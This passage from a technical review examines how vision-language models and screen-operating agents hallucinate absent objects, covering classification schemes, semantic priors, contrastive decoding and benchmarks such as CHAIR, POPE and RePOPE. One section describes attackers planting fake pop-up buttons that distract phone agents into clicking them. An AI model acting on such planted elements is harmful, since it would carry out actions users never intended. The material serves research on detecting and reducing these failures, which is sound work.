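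The annotators would still label it an error, since they judge the immediate effect of each step. The label and the formula can disagree in other ways too:

| What the agent does | False claim about an element? | Large loss of value? | Label under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a missing arrow on its last allowed step | yes | yes | existence |
| Clicks a missing arrow with many steps left | yes | probably not | existence |
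| Mentions a missing arrow, then uses the system command | yes | no | no fatal hallucination |
| Sees the screen correctly but ignores an important instruction | no | yes | instruction |

Liu and colleagues would call the first three rows hallucinations because each contains a false claim, but they would exclude the last row. When an agent's beliefs are correct, they call ignoring its goal an instruction-following error and merely choosing a bad action a planning error.

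Their definition fits invented elements better, because whether an agent made up an arrow should not depend on how many steps it had left. The value-based definition is more useful for deciding which errors deserve attention, since a user may not care about an arrow that the agent mentioned but never clicked.

A definition based on claims is hard to apply to agents because a click is not a claim. Someone has to translate its coordinates into one, such as "there is something to click here" or "the back button is here". If the click misses a real back button, only the second translation reflects the fact that the button exists. Liu and colleagues leave this translation to the test designer, so their definition still requires a trace or a known target.

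### Classifying clicks by distance

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, avoided traces altogether. They placed icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked a model for the coordinates of one of them. Because they knew the box around every icon, they could sort each answer by distance:

1. If the point is inside the target's box, the response is correct.
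2. Otherwise, if it is closer to that box than a set threshold, it is a "biased" hallucination.
3. Otherwise, if it is that close to any other icon's box, it is a "misleading" hallucination.
4. Otherwise, it is a "confusion" hallucination.

The order of these tests matters. Suppose coordinates run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.05, and the target's box extends from 0.40 to 0.46 in both directions. A neighbouring icon at the same height begins at 0.48. A click 0.49 from the left edge, level with both icons, lands on the neighbour. But because the click is only 0.03 from the target, the procedure labels it "biased", which Tao and colleagues interpret as recognising the right icon but slightly misjudging its position.

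They also measured distances on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of real interfaces. The model ShowUI-2B hit the target in 75.9% of cases and hit the target or came within 0.05 of it in 84.5%, so more than a third of its errors were near misses. Another 6.1% of its answers were more than 0.30 away.

"Confusion" errors are the closest match to a click on a missing arrow, because the point belongs to no icon. They made up only a small fraction of results in the icon test. But the requested icon was always present, so the test doesn't measure how often a model gives a location for an absent one. Under Jin and colleagues' protocol, a click on blank space while looking for a real icon would normally count as a relation error, however far it was from that icon.

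Tao and colleagues also checked whether a model's scores could distinguish types of error. Their Peak Sharpness Score is high when the scores for the digits 0 to 9 peak sharply at the digit the model writes. ShowUI-2B averaged 0.59 for correct answers, 0.54 for biased ones and 0.40 for the rest. These averages support the idea that near misses are mostly errors of position. But the standard deviations were above 0.3, so the groups overlap too much for the score to classify a single click.

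The earlier paper *VGA* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used "hallucination" more loosely, for two kinds of error in models that answer questions about interfaces. In the first, the model relies too much on text and neglects layout and other visual cues. In the second, it matches words superficially. For example, a model asked how to start painting might choose a button marked "start now" because of the shared word, although the right one is marked "drawing". Both buttons exist, so Jin and colleagues would probably call this an attribute error. Meng and colleagues sorted errors by their presumed cause and had no separate class for absent elements.

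### Elements that someone else has planted

An attacker can put a false element on the screen, such as a pop-up with a fake "Back" button. An agent that clicks it has not invented an element, because the button is in the screenshot. If something on the screen shows that the button does not belong to the app, the agent has misjudged the button's function, which is an attribute error. If the imitation is perfect, even the best possible agent with the same information might click it, so Jin and colleagues' definition would not count the click as a hallucination.

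Dong and colleagues review research in which pop-ups easily distracted phone agents. Telling the agents to watch for distractions as they reasoned made them more likely to be distracted. Better perception alone would not prevent such distraction, since an agent with perfect vision would still see the pop-up.

Text on the screen can also contribute to an invention. In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, an agent had to paste a web address it had copied earlier. It failed to use the paste command, and the address was missing from its history, so it made one up from text on the screen. Jin and colleagues label this a fact error and call it a form of "environment injection", although they do not mention anyone planting the text. The text was real, but the agent wrongly treated it as the address it had copied.

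A planted element and an invented one can also occur together. Suppose a fake banner reads "Tap the arrow below to go back", but there is no arrow below it. The banner is part of the observation, but an agent that taps the empty space has still invented the arrow.

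## Why models report what they expect: semantic priors

Semantic priors, a model's expectations from context and training, are the usual explanation for existence hallucinations, including Jin and colleagues' case of the missing back arrow. These expectations have several sources:

- Objects that appear together in training images. After training on photographs of ski slopes with skiers, a model may report a person on an empty slope. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) mentions skiing scenes without a person among the cases that earlier research had tried.
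- Word sequences in training text. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the model LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It wrote "seven" whether or not it received the picture.
- Standard interface layouts. A model may expect a back button in its usual corner on every screen.
- The wording of the request. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes requests that overstate a number, such as asking for a description of four waterlilies in a picture of three. Models often corrected small numbers, but with more objects they increasingly adopted the number in the request.

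A prior is useful when an image is blurred or hides part of an object. It causes an error when it outweighs good evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Let w be the weight that the model gives to the visual evidence, with w = 1 for full weight:

odds that the button is there = prior odds × (evidence ratio)^w

Suppose a model has prior odds of 4 to 1 that a screen has a back button. The corner where the button would be looks empty, which is ten times as likely on a screen without the button as on a screen with it. If the model gives this evidence full weight, the odds fall to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, a probability of 29%, and it should report no button. If it instead underweights the evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.3, the odds are 4 × (1/10)^0.3, or about 2. The probability is then 67%, and the model reports a button.

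The model could also arrive at 67% while giving the evidence its full weight, if the vision encoder represents the corner so poorly that the evidence against a button is only 2 to 1. The odds of a button are again 4 × 1/2 = 2. The prior contributes to the error in both cases, but the language model underweights good evidence in the first and receives only weak evidence in the second. We can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

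Ren and colleagues argue that the language model is mainly at fault. Their argument has three steps:

1. The vision encoder usually registers whether an object is there, even when the full model gets it wrong.
2. When the model is wrong, its output is close to what it would produce without the image.
3. Suppressing the text-only prediction reduces the error.

### What the vision encoder registers

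Ren and colleagues tested the encoder on its own, using questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, has a companion text encoder that gives a fitting caption a vector similar to the photograph's. Ren and colleagues compared the photograph's vector with the vector for "A photo of a [object]" and used the similarity to judge whether the object was present. This probe was right in 83.0% of cases, with 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall.

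These figures look like strong support for the claim, but LLaVA's wrong answers were of two kinds. It had invented some objects and overlooked others. The three scores together determine how many questions there were of each kind. For every 1,000 wrong answers, the approximate numbers are:

| | Object present, LLaVA overlooked it | Object absent, LLaVA invented it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe right | 803 | 27 |
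| CLIP probe wrong | 14 | 156 |
| Total | 817 | 183 |

A probe that always answered "present" would have scored 82% on these questions. When LLaVA had invented an object, the CLIP probe was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP registers objects that are there, but it suggests that in existence hallucinations, CLIP usually fails to register that the object is absent.

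The probe doesn't prove that CLIP can't detect when an object is absent. A stricter similarity threshold would reject more absent objects but would also miss more real ones. The probe also uses a single summary vector for the whole photograph, while LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP alone scored 83.33% on one set of POPE questions, while LLaVA, which is built on CLIP, scored 91.33%. The paper concludes that CLIP makes perceptual errors of its own and that LLaVA's later training partly compensates for them. If so, the patch vectors contain information that comparing summary vectors can't reveal.

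Swapping the encoder is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of a LLaVA-style model with different vision encoders but the same starting language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On their benchmark, VHBench-10, the version with CLIP did comparatively well at judging whether objects were present. DINOv2, which is known for capturing fine visual detail, was better for colours and actions, and Vary, which specialises in recognising text, was better for text in images.

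The encoders also differed greatly on POPE. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so the published precision and recall also give the share of absent objects that each version reported as present:

| Vision encoder | Speciality | Real objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | matching images with captions | 81.1% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | fine visual detail | 82.6% | 7.3% |
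| SAM | outlining objects | 85.6% | 24.4% |
| Vary | recognising text | 87.4% | 39.1% |

All versions started with the same language model, so what it had learned from text cannot explain the difference between 6% and 39%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because training then changed the language model too. Every encoder also received images of 336 by 336 pixels, which may have handicapped an encoder made for reading text. Still, a difference this large would be unlikely if the encoder played only a minor part. A language prior may be present in every version and determine the answer mainly when the encoder provides too little evidence against it.

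### Answers with and without the image

For the next step of the argument, Ren and colleagues compared two sets of token probabilities. One, p_m, came from LLaVA with the image and the question, and the other, p_u, from its language model with the question alone. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p_m ‖ p_u) = Σ p_m(y) × ln(p_m(y) / p_u(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y, and the result is zero if the image doesn't change their probabilities. Suppose the text alone gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. If the image lowers "yes" to 60%, the divergence is 0.02. If it lowers "yes" to 10%, the divergence is 0.79.

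The average divergence between LLaVA's predictions with and without the image was 1.20 for questions it answered correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong, so the image changed the prediction less when the model was wrong. This would happen if the language model gave too little weight to the visual evidence, but a poor encoder would have the same effect. In the back button example, the odds start at 4 and end at 2 under both explanations, so the divergence is identical.

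*Revisit What You See* (2025) examined 190 points in captions where a model named an absent object. At 95.8% of them, the 500 most probable tokens, out of a vocabulary of 151,665, included at least one object that was in the image. The paper concludes that the model had the correct visual information and failed to select it. That is a generous reading, because 500 candidates can include many common nouns, and "chair" might be among them even without an image.

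The paper's other comparison is more convincing. With the image, the model gave real objects a higher average probability than invented ones. When the researchers removed the image vectors and kept the caption text the same, the order reversed. The image therefore counteracted the text's bias toward invented objects, but not strongly enough where the model made errors.

If invented words come from text, they should depend less on the image than correct words do. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested this with a contrastive score for how much each word depends on the image. The score's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen invented word as less dependent on the image than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.588 on 50 photographs and 0.574 in a test with 100 photographs and 115 invented words. Chance level is 0.5, so the score is far too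 weak to pick out individual inventions. On average, the invented words depended on the image almost as much as the correct ones, with scores of 0.185 and 0.211 respectively.

The model's uncertainty about its next word did worse than chance at identifying invented words, scoring 0.380. Reversing the measure would raise the score to 0.62, above the contrastive score. The model was presumably more certain of its invented words than of its correct ones. This would be expected if the invented words fit their context well, but 50 photographs are too few to confirm it.

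### Contrastive decoding

The last step of the argument is a method for reducing the error. Contrastive decoding compares the model's normal prediction with one made from poorer evidence, and favours the words that gain from the better evidence. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. NoLan computes the logits once with the image (l_m) and once with the text alone (l_u), and combines them:

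l = l_m + α × (l_m − l_u)

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and the basic version of NoLan uses α = 1. Take the kitchen photograph with two cups on the table and no bowl. The model has written "On the table there is a", and these are invented logits for the next word:

| Candidate | With image | Text only | Combined (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| cup | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

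Between these two words, ordinary decoding gives "bowl" a probability of 60%. The probability from the text alone is even higher, so the image must have lowered it. The combined logits reduce the probability of "bowl" to 33%.

The subtraction can also promote nonsense. If "xylophone" had a logit of −2 with the image and −8 without it, its combined logit would be 4, higher than that of both real candidates. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses a common safeguard that discards every token whose ordinary probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. A fraction of 10% would exclude "xylophone", whose ordinary probability is only 0.7% of that of "bowl".

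NoLan reduces object hallucination. POPE's hardest questions ask about absent objects that often occur with the objects in the photograph. On those questions for COCO images, the basic version of NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.2%. Based on accuracy and F1, the share of absent objects that the model reported fell from about 15% to 10%, and the share of real objects that it found rose from 73% to 76%.

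Visual contrastive decoding is an older method that uses a distorted image for comparison instead of no image. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on these questions to 80.9%, but by the same calculation, the share of absent objects that the model reported also rose, from about 15% to 20%. Accuracy improved only because the model found more of the real objects, so a method can score higher on a hallucination benchmark while causing more existence hallucinations.

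A second version of NoLan adjusts α at each step, so that it is larger when the image has changed the prediction less:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the two divergences, D(p_m ‖ p_u) and D(p_u ‖ p_m). The adjustment is small. At the average divergences Ren and colleagues measured, α is 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones. This version reached 83.8% on the hardest COCO questions, slightly more than the basic version, but the gain may come from a larger α overall rather than from the adjustment.

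The success of NoLan doesn't show whether the language model neglected good evidence or the encoder supplied weak evidence, because the method helps equally in both cases. In terms of odds, it leaves the prior unchanged and raises the weight of the evidence from w to (1 + α) × w. With α = 1, if the language model neglected good evidence against the back button, that evidence now counts to the power 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the probability of "present" falls from 67% to 50%. If the encoder supplied weak evidence of 2 to 1, that evidence now counts twice, as 4 to 1, and the probability also falls to 50%. If the encoder had encoded a shadow as a button, the method would strengthen the error.

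Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to priors. In Ren and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary decoding picks each token at random according to its probability, and the NoLan formula makes these choices less random. If the text alone favors neither answer and adding the image makes "no" 70% likely, α = 1 raises this to 84%. Comparing NoLan with a baseline that always picks the most probable answer would show how much of the gain remains.

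The text-only prediction also doesn't capture expectations that come from the image. A photograph of a beach may lead the model to expect a surfboard that isn't there, even if the question alone would not. The difference l_m − l_u is then positive for "surfboard", and NoLan would make this hallucination more likely.

Chen and colleagues' method is better suited to this problem. It covers the most prominent parts of the photograph, by default 80% of its area, and uses the covered version for comparison. If the remaining sand and water still suggest a surfboard, the subtraction lowers the surfboard's score. On the hardest POPE questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 77.4% to 81.9%, while the older method with a noisy image reached 79.4%.

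### Why inventions come late in long answers

In long descriptions, hallucinated objects tend to appear late. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that length itself is not the cause, contrary to the explanation that errors accumulate as the text gets longer. They had three models describe 500 photographs and recorded how far into the answer each object appeared, as a fraction of the answer's length. They then changed the context in two separate tests. In one, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its area. In the other, they added two sentences about the photograph to the request and asked for further details.

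The model invented objects earlier in its answer when the photograph was cropped and when the request already named the obvious objects. It invented them earlier still when Zheng and colleagues added more sentences to the request. They propose that the model runs out of things it recognises but continues in order to give a complete answer. Cropping leaves fewer objects in the photograph, and naming the obvious ones leaves fewer to mention. If answer length alone caused the inventions, the first sentences should be equally reliable in all these conditions.

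Zheng and colleagues also asked for descriptions of each photograph using five different prompts. On average, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five descriptions, and the rest appeared in at least two. This repetition suggests that particular photographs lead models to invent particular objects, since a general tendency to make things up would not repeat the same objects so consistently.

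The semantic prior is therefore more complicated than a fixed preference for certain words. It changes with every sentence the model writes, and it includes the expectation that there is more to say. The findings concern where inventions occur, not how many there are, so they do not show that cropping or a longer request makes a model invent more. The models tested, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL Chat and MiniGPT-4, are also old.

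When the models named a real object, their attention was concentrated on the relevant part of the photograph. For invented objects, attention was spread out, in a pattern that was similar from one invented object to another. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) found the same difference after grouping image vectors by region, so that attention to a large object covering many patches would not count as scattered. Scattered attention could mean that the model had no visual support for the object and followed the text, or that it processed many parts of the image without finding clear evidence of the object.

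### Interventions inside the model

To find what causes a hallucination, researchers can alter part of the model and see whether the answer changes. In the experiment with overstated numbers, switching off a few attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, reduced the error by at least 40%. Those heads helped copy the number from the request into the answer. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studied requests that contradict the image about an object, and found that some heads pushed the model towards the text's version while others counteracted that push.

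In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in five models, including Qwen3-VL. They used 1,000 of POPE's hardest questions and ran each model in three ways:

1. They gave it the normal image.
2. They added so much noise to the image vectors that its accuracy fell to chance.
3. They kept the noise but restored one component to its state in the normal run.

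If restoring a component in the third run improves the answer, that component carries useful visual information. The researchers used the name "grounding pathway" for components that helped more on questions the model answered correctly, and "hallucination pathway" for those that had a larger effect on questions where the model invented an object.

They then reduced the output of the hallucination components to a quarter or a half of its normal strength. On 400 new questions, hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, depending on the model, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The smallest drop was in LLaVA, from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of no more than eight answers. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components did not help. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

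These results show that certain components contribute to hallucinations, but they are weaker evidence that those components carry a language prior. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that restoring grounding components pushed the answer towards the truth when the model had been right, but towards the hallucination when it had been wrong. They infer that the prior had taken over the components that normally carry visual evidence.

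A simpler explanation is that the measurement itself partly produces this result. When the normal run gave a wrong answer, restoring any influential component from that run will tend to bring that answer back. For example, if a coat looked like a person, restoring the visual information would make "person" more likely without any help from language.

The intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but it had little effect on attribute errors in most of them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that invented objects and wrong relations come from language priors, and that wrong colours or shapes come from imprecise vision. This is plausible because objects and relations are often easy to guess from context, but the experiment did not test it directly.

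An intervention can also reduce invented objects by making the model mention fewer objects overall. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 attention heads that paid less attention to the image around invented words, and adjusted them with a little extra training and a control applied as the model wrote. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

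### When the whole image is missing

When a model describes an image it never received, the description must come from the text and from training, not from a poor encoder or a misleading photograph. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which OpenAI removed all images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. The earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

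*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, without giving them any images. One question, for example, asked what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. An answer counted as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or pointing out that there was no image. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models did this more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included the kind of extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 9%, because the questions and settings differed, but they show that a low rate in one test may not hold in another.

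Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, much more often overall. A semantic prior can therefore poorly match what is common in the world. It may reflect what people write about, and people presumably ask about a scan more often when something is wrong.

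Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks, and four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses. If a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark of yes/no questions, tossing a coin would keep 62.5% of that accuracy. The questions also contain more clues than they seem to. A language model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat the large models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

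When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. They suggest that a model can either guess cautiously or answer as if it had seen an image. If so, the expectation that there is an image would itself be a prior.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that such answers arise in two ways. The model may answer from clues in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answer from that. They looked for signs of this behaviour when an image was present. They labelled a model's answer "mirage-like" if it gave nearly the same answer without the image, and normal if it said it could not answer without the image.

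They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. To keep differences between questions small, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the wording alone changed the label. A linear classifier was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for the larger Qwen3-VL, where chance is 50%. They detected no signal in the vision encoder, but this isn't evidence that the hallucinations come from the language model, because the questions in each pair differ only in wording and an encoder that receives only the image produces the same output for both.

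The labels are also indirect, because a model can give the same answer with and without an image and still have used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave a causal test of their two sources to future work. If the distinction is right, NoLan's text-only comparison should counter both sources, but removing clues from benchmark questions would address only the first.

### From photographs to screens

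All of these experiments used photographs, charts or scientific and medical images, and direct tests of semantic priors on app screens seem scarce. Models that operate screens are built in the same way as the models tested, often from the same language models, so they probably have similar priors. These priors may even be stronger for interfaces, because back arrows and search icons appear in their usual places more consistently than cups or chairs do.

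Visual evidence against the prior is also likely to be weaker on a screen than in a photograph. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the image vectors lowered POPE accuracy by only about 3% for Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5. The paper takes this as a sign that the benchmark hardly requires vision, but photographs are redundant. An object that fills a tenth of a photograph covers about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 vectors, and about 14 of those would survive the deletion. An icon that covers only one vector would have a 75% chance of losing it, and an icon that covers two would have a 56% chance of losing both. Neighbouring vectors may contain traces of the icon, but a model could still do well on photographs with an encoder that is too coarse for screens. Errors in reading the screen might then explain many invented icons.

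Requests to agents, such as "Click the back arrow," often presuppose that an element exists, as the question about four waterlilies does and POPE's "Is there a dog in the image?" does not. An agent's history may add to the expectation. If the agent has used a back arrow on the last five screens, the text before its next action makes another one likely, much as earlier sentences do in a long caption.

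*MissingBench-Verified* suggests how to test this. It removes an essential part of an object from a picture, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and current models consistently report that the part is still there. Researchers could likewise erase the back arrow from screenshots, some where an arrow is standard and some where it is unusual, and ask an agent to click it. If expectations about layout cause the error, the agent should click more often on the standard screens, and its clicks should land where the arrow normally is. If poor vision is the main cause, the error should depend more on how small the icons are and how crowded the screen is.

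## Questions and captions about objects missing from a photograph

Researchers first measured existence hallucination in short photo captions, several years before current VLMs. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two forms:

CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

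CHAIRs = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph showed no bench. To score the caption, a program uses a list of synonyms to match its words to COCO's 80 categories, so "woman" becomes "person". The caption then mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is absent, so CHAIRi is 1/3, and CHAIRs counts the whole caption as hallucinated.

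The program treats an object as present if it is in COCO's labels or in the captions people wrote for the same photograph. Either source alone would produce false alarms. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, so a model that correctly wrote "table" could seem to have invented one. The human captions also leave out many objects.

Captioning models in 2018 invented an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. The usual quality scores did little to penalize these errors. CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human captions, gave the bench caption 0.87 and an accurate caption without the bench only 0.54. When developers trained one model directly to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

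CHAIR has two main weaknesses. It ignores anything outside the 80 categories, so an invented chandelier is not counted. Its scores also depend heavily on how much a model writes. If every mentioned object had a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an invented object, compared with 40% of captions with ten.

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) showed that the wording of a request can strongly affect how often a model invents objects. When they asked the original LLaVA to "generate a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", the captions were about 40% longer and the share rose to 62.7%. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model on CHAIRi, the proportion of mentioned objects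 that are invented. InstructBLIP, the best model in both tests, invented an object in fewer than 4% of its captions, but its captions were only about a tenth as long as LLaVA's.

CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which are far longer than the captions of 2018. CHAIR scores are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit are the same.

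### Asking about absent objects

Li and colleagues replaced captions with the yes/no questions of POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). For each of 500 COCO photographs, POPE asks about three objects in the picture and three absent ones. It has three versions, which share the same photographs and differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- Random: any categories that the photograph lacks.
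- Popular: the most common categories in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
- Adversarial: the absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

For a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, the random version might include a question about a giraffe, which a model could reject just by recognising an office. The adversarial version might include a question about a laptop, which is likely in such a scene, so the model has to detect that the picture doesn't show one. The adversarial version is therefore the best of the three for testing semantic priors.

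Li and colleagues had reason to expect that models would often invent common objects too. In captions from four models, the ten most common COCO categories, an eighth of all categories, accounted for 42% to 55% of invented objects.

InstructBLIP's results in May 2023 followed the expected order. In the table, the share of absent objects reported is twice the share of "yes" answers minus the share of real objects found:

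| POPE version | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Real objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 55.2% | 93.9% | 16% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 62.6% | 93.9% | 31% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 69.0% | 93.3% | 45% |

If every answer were correct, 50% would be "yes", so a much higher share can indicate a tendency to answer "yes". If that tendency didn't depend on the object, the share would be about the same in all three versions. InstructBLIP's share rose by 14 percentage points, and that increase must come from the choice of absent objects.

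Other models simply answered "yes". MultiModal-GPT did so for every question in the popular and adversarial versions. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, but its F1 score was 66.7% because its recall was 100% and its precision 50%. Random guessing would give an F1 of 50%, and always answering "no" would give zero. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main score, so POPE rankings can favour models that answer "yes" too readily.

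They also argued that POPE depends less on wording than CHAIR does. Across four wordings, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIRi. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the standard questions. A model that agrees with almost everything gets an F1 near 66.7% however the question is phrased.

### Wrong labels and familiar pictures

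POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the questions marked "yes", 9.3% should have been "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those marked "no", 1.7% should have been "yes" and 4.3% were ambiguous.

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or a kite carried over the shoulder like an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels came from objects the original annotators had overlooked, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. One ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

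Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. The ranking changed considerably:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Absent objects reported on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 13.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 13.1% |
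| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 3.9% |

The original labels penalised models for being cautious about reporting objects. Under those labels, InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 real objects, but after the correction it missed only about 78. Many of the others were not in the photographs or depended on how the object was defined. The model ranked first under the original labels reported absent objects more than three times as often as the model ranked twelfth.

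On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because answers that COCO's wrong labels had marked as correct were now counted as errors. In at least some of these errors, the model misnamed a real object rather than inventing one, for example by agreeing that a scooter is a motorcycle.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the apparent errors. *SpecLook* (November 2026) reported 234 apparently wrong POPE answers from a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the image. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of these answers were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

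Good models are also hard to compare using the corrected labels, because by April 2025 many open models were already right more than 90% of the time about both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend using harder tests alongside POPE.

POPE scores are also harder to interpret when models have trained on similar material. COCO is a common source of training images, and some researchers train models on the kind of question used in POPE. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, describes training on about 160,000 yes/no questions about COCO images, drawn from the same 80 categories, before testing on POPE. A higher score after such training may show that the model has practised the test, and is weak evidence of how it would perform on other pictures and objects.

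### Searching the web for misleading pictures

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, started from the opposite end. They chose an object and searched a collection of billions of web images, ReLAION-5B, for pictures that make a model report it wrongly. Their question was "Can you see a [object] in this image?", and the search ran without human labels:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a hummingbird, one such scene is a garden full of red flowers.
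2. In one version of the method, an image generator turns each description into a picture and adjusts it until the VLM is likely to answer "yes". The other version skips this step and searches with the descriptions themselves.
3. For each description or generated picture, the program retrieves 20 similar images from the web collection. It keeps an image if the VLM says "yes" and a separate object detector gives the object a confidence of no more than 0.1.
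4. For each image it kept, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, discards near-duplicates and applies the same two tests.
5. It groups the surviving images into clusters of similar pictures.

The fourth step distinguishes a systematic error from an accidental one. A model that reports a missing hummingbird in one photograph of a flower garden may be responding to an odd detail, but if it makes the same error in fifty similar photographs, the type of scene is probably the cause.

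The adjustment in the second step minimises the sum of two terms:

−ln P(VLM answers "yes") − ln(1 − detector's confidence)

The first term falls as the VLM becomes more likely to output "yes". The second term rises if the detector finds the object, which stops the generator from simply drawing it. In one run for "fortune cookie", the probability of "yes" rose from 18% to 85%, so the first term fell from 1.71 to 0.16, while the detector's confidence stayed near zero.

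Augustin and colleagues applied the method to 380 object categories and three models: PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine the results for all three models, so the same picture can count more than once. The generated pictures led to about 608,000 of the images and the written descriptions to 340,000.

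In one cluster, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in many photographs of mountainsides without any bird. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the name caused these errors, since several American mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak. They checked some of the photographs, which showed other mountains, so the model seems to have linked the word to mountain scenery in general. Other clusters are harder to explain. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, though the pictures showed a different kind.

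The detector sometimes missed an object that was there. To estimate how often, the researchers looked at ten images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images, and 7.8% were unclear. For comparison, they examined the 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma had supposedly reported an object that wasn't there. The object was present in 25.5% of those cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. The automatic search therefore produced cleaner examples of hallucination than PaliGemma's supposed errors on POPE.

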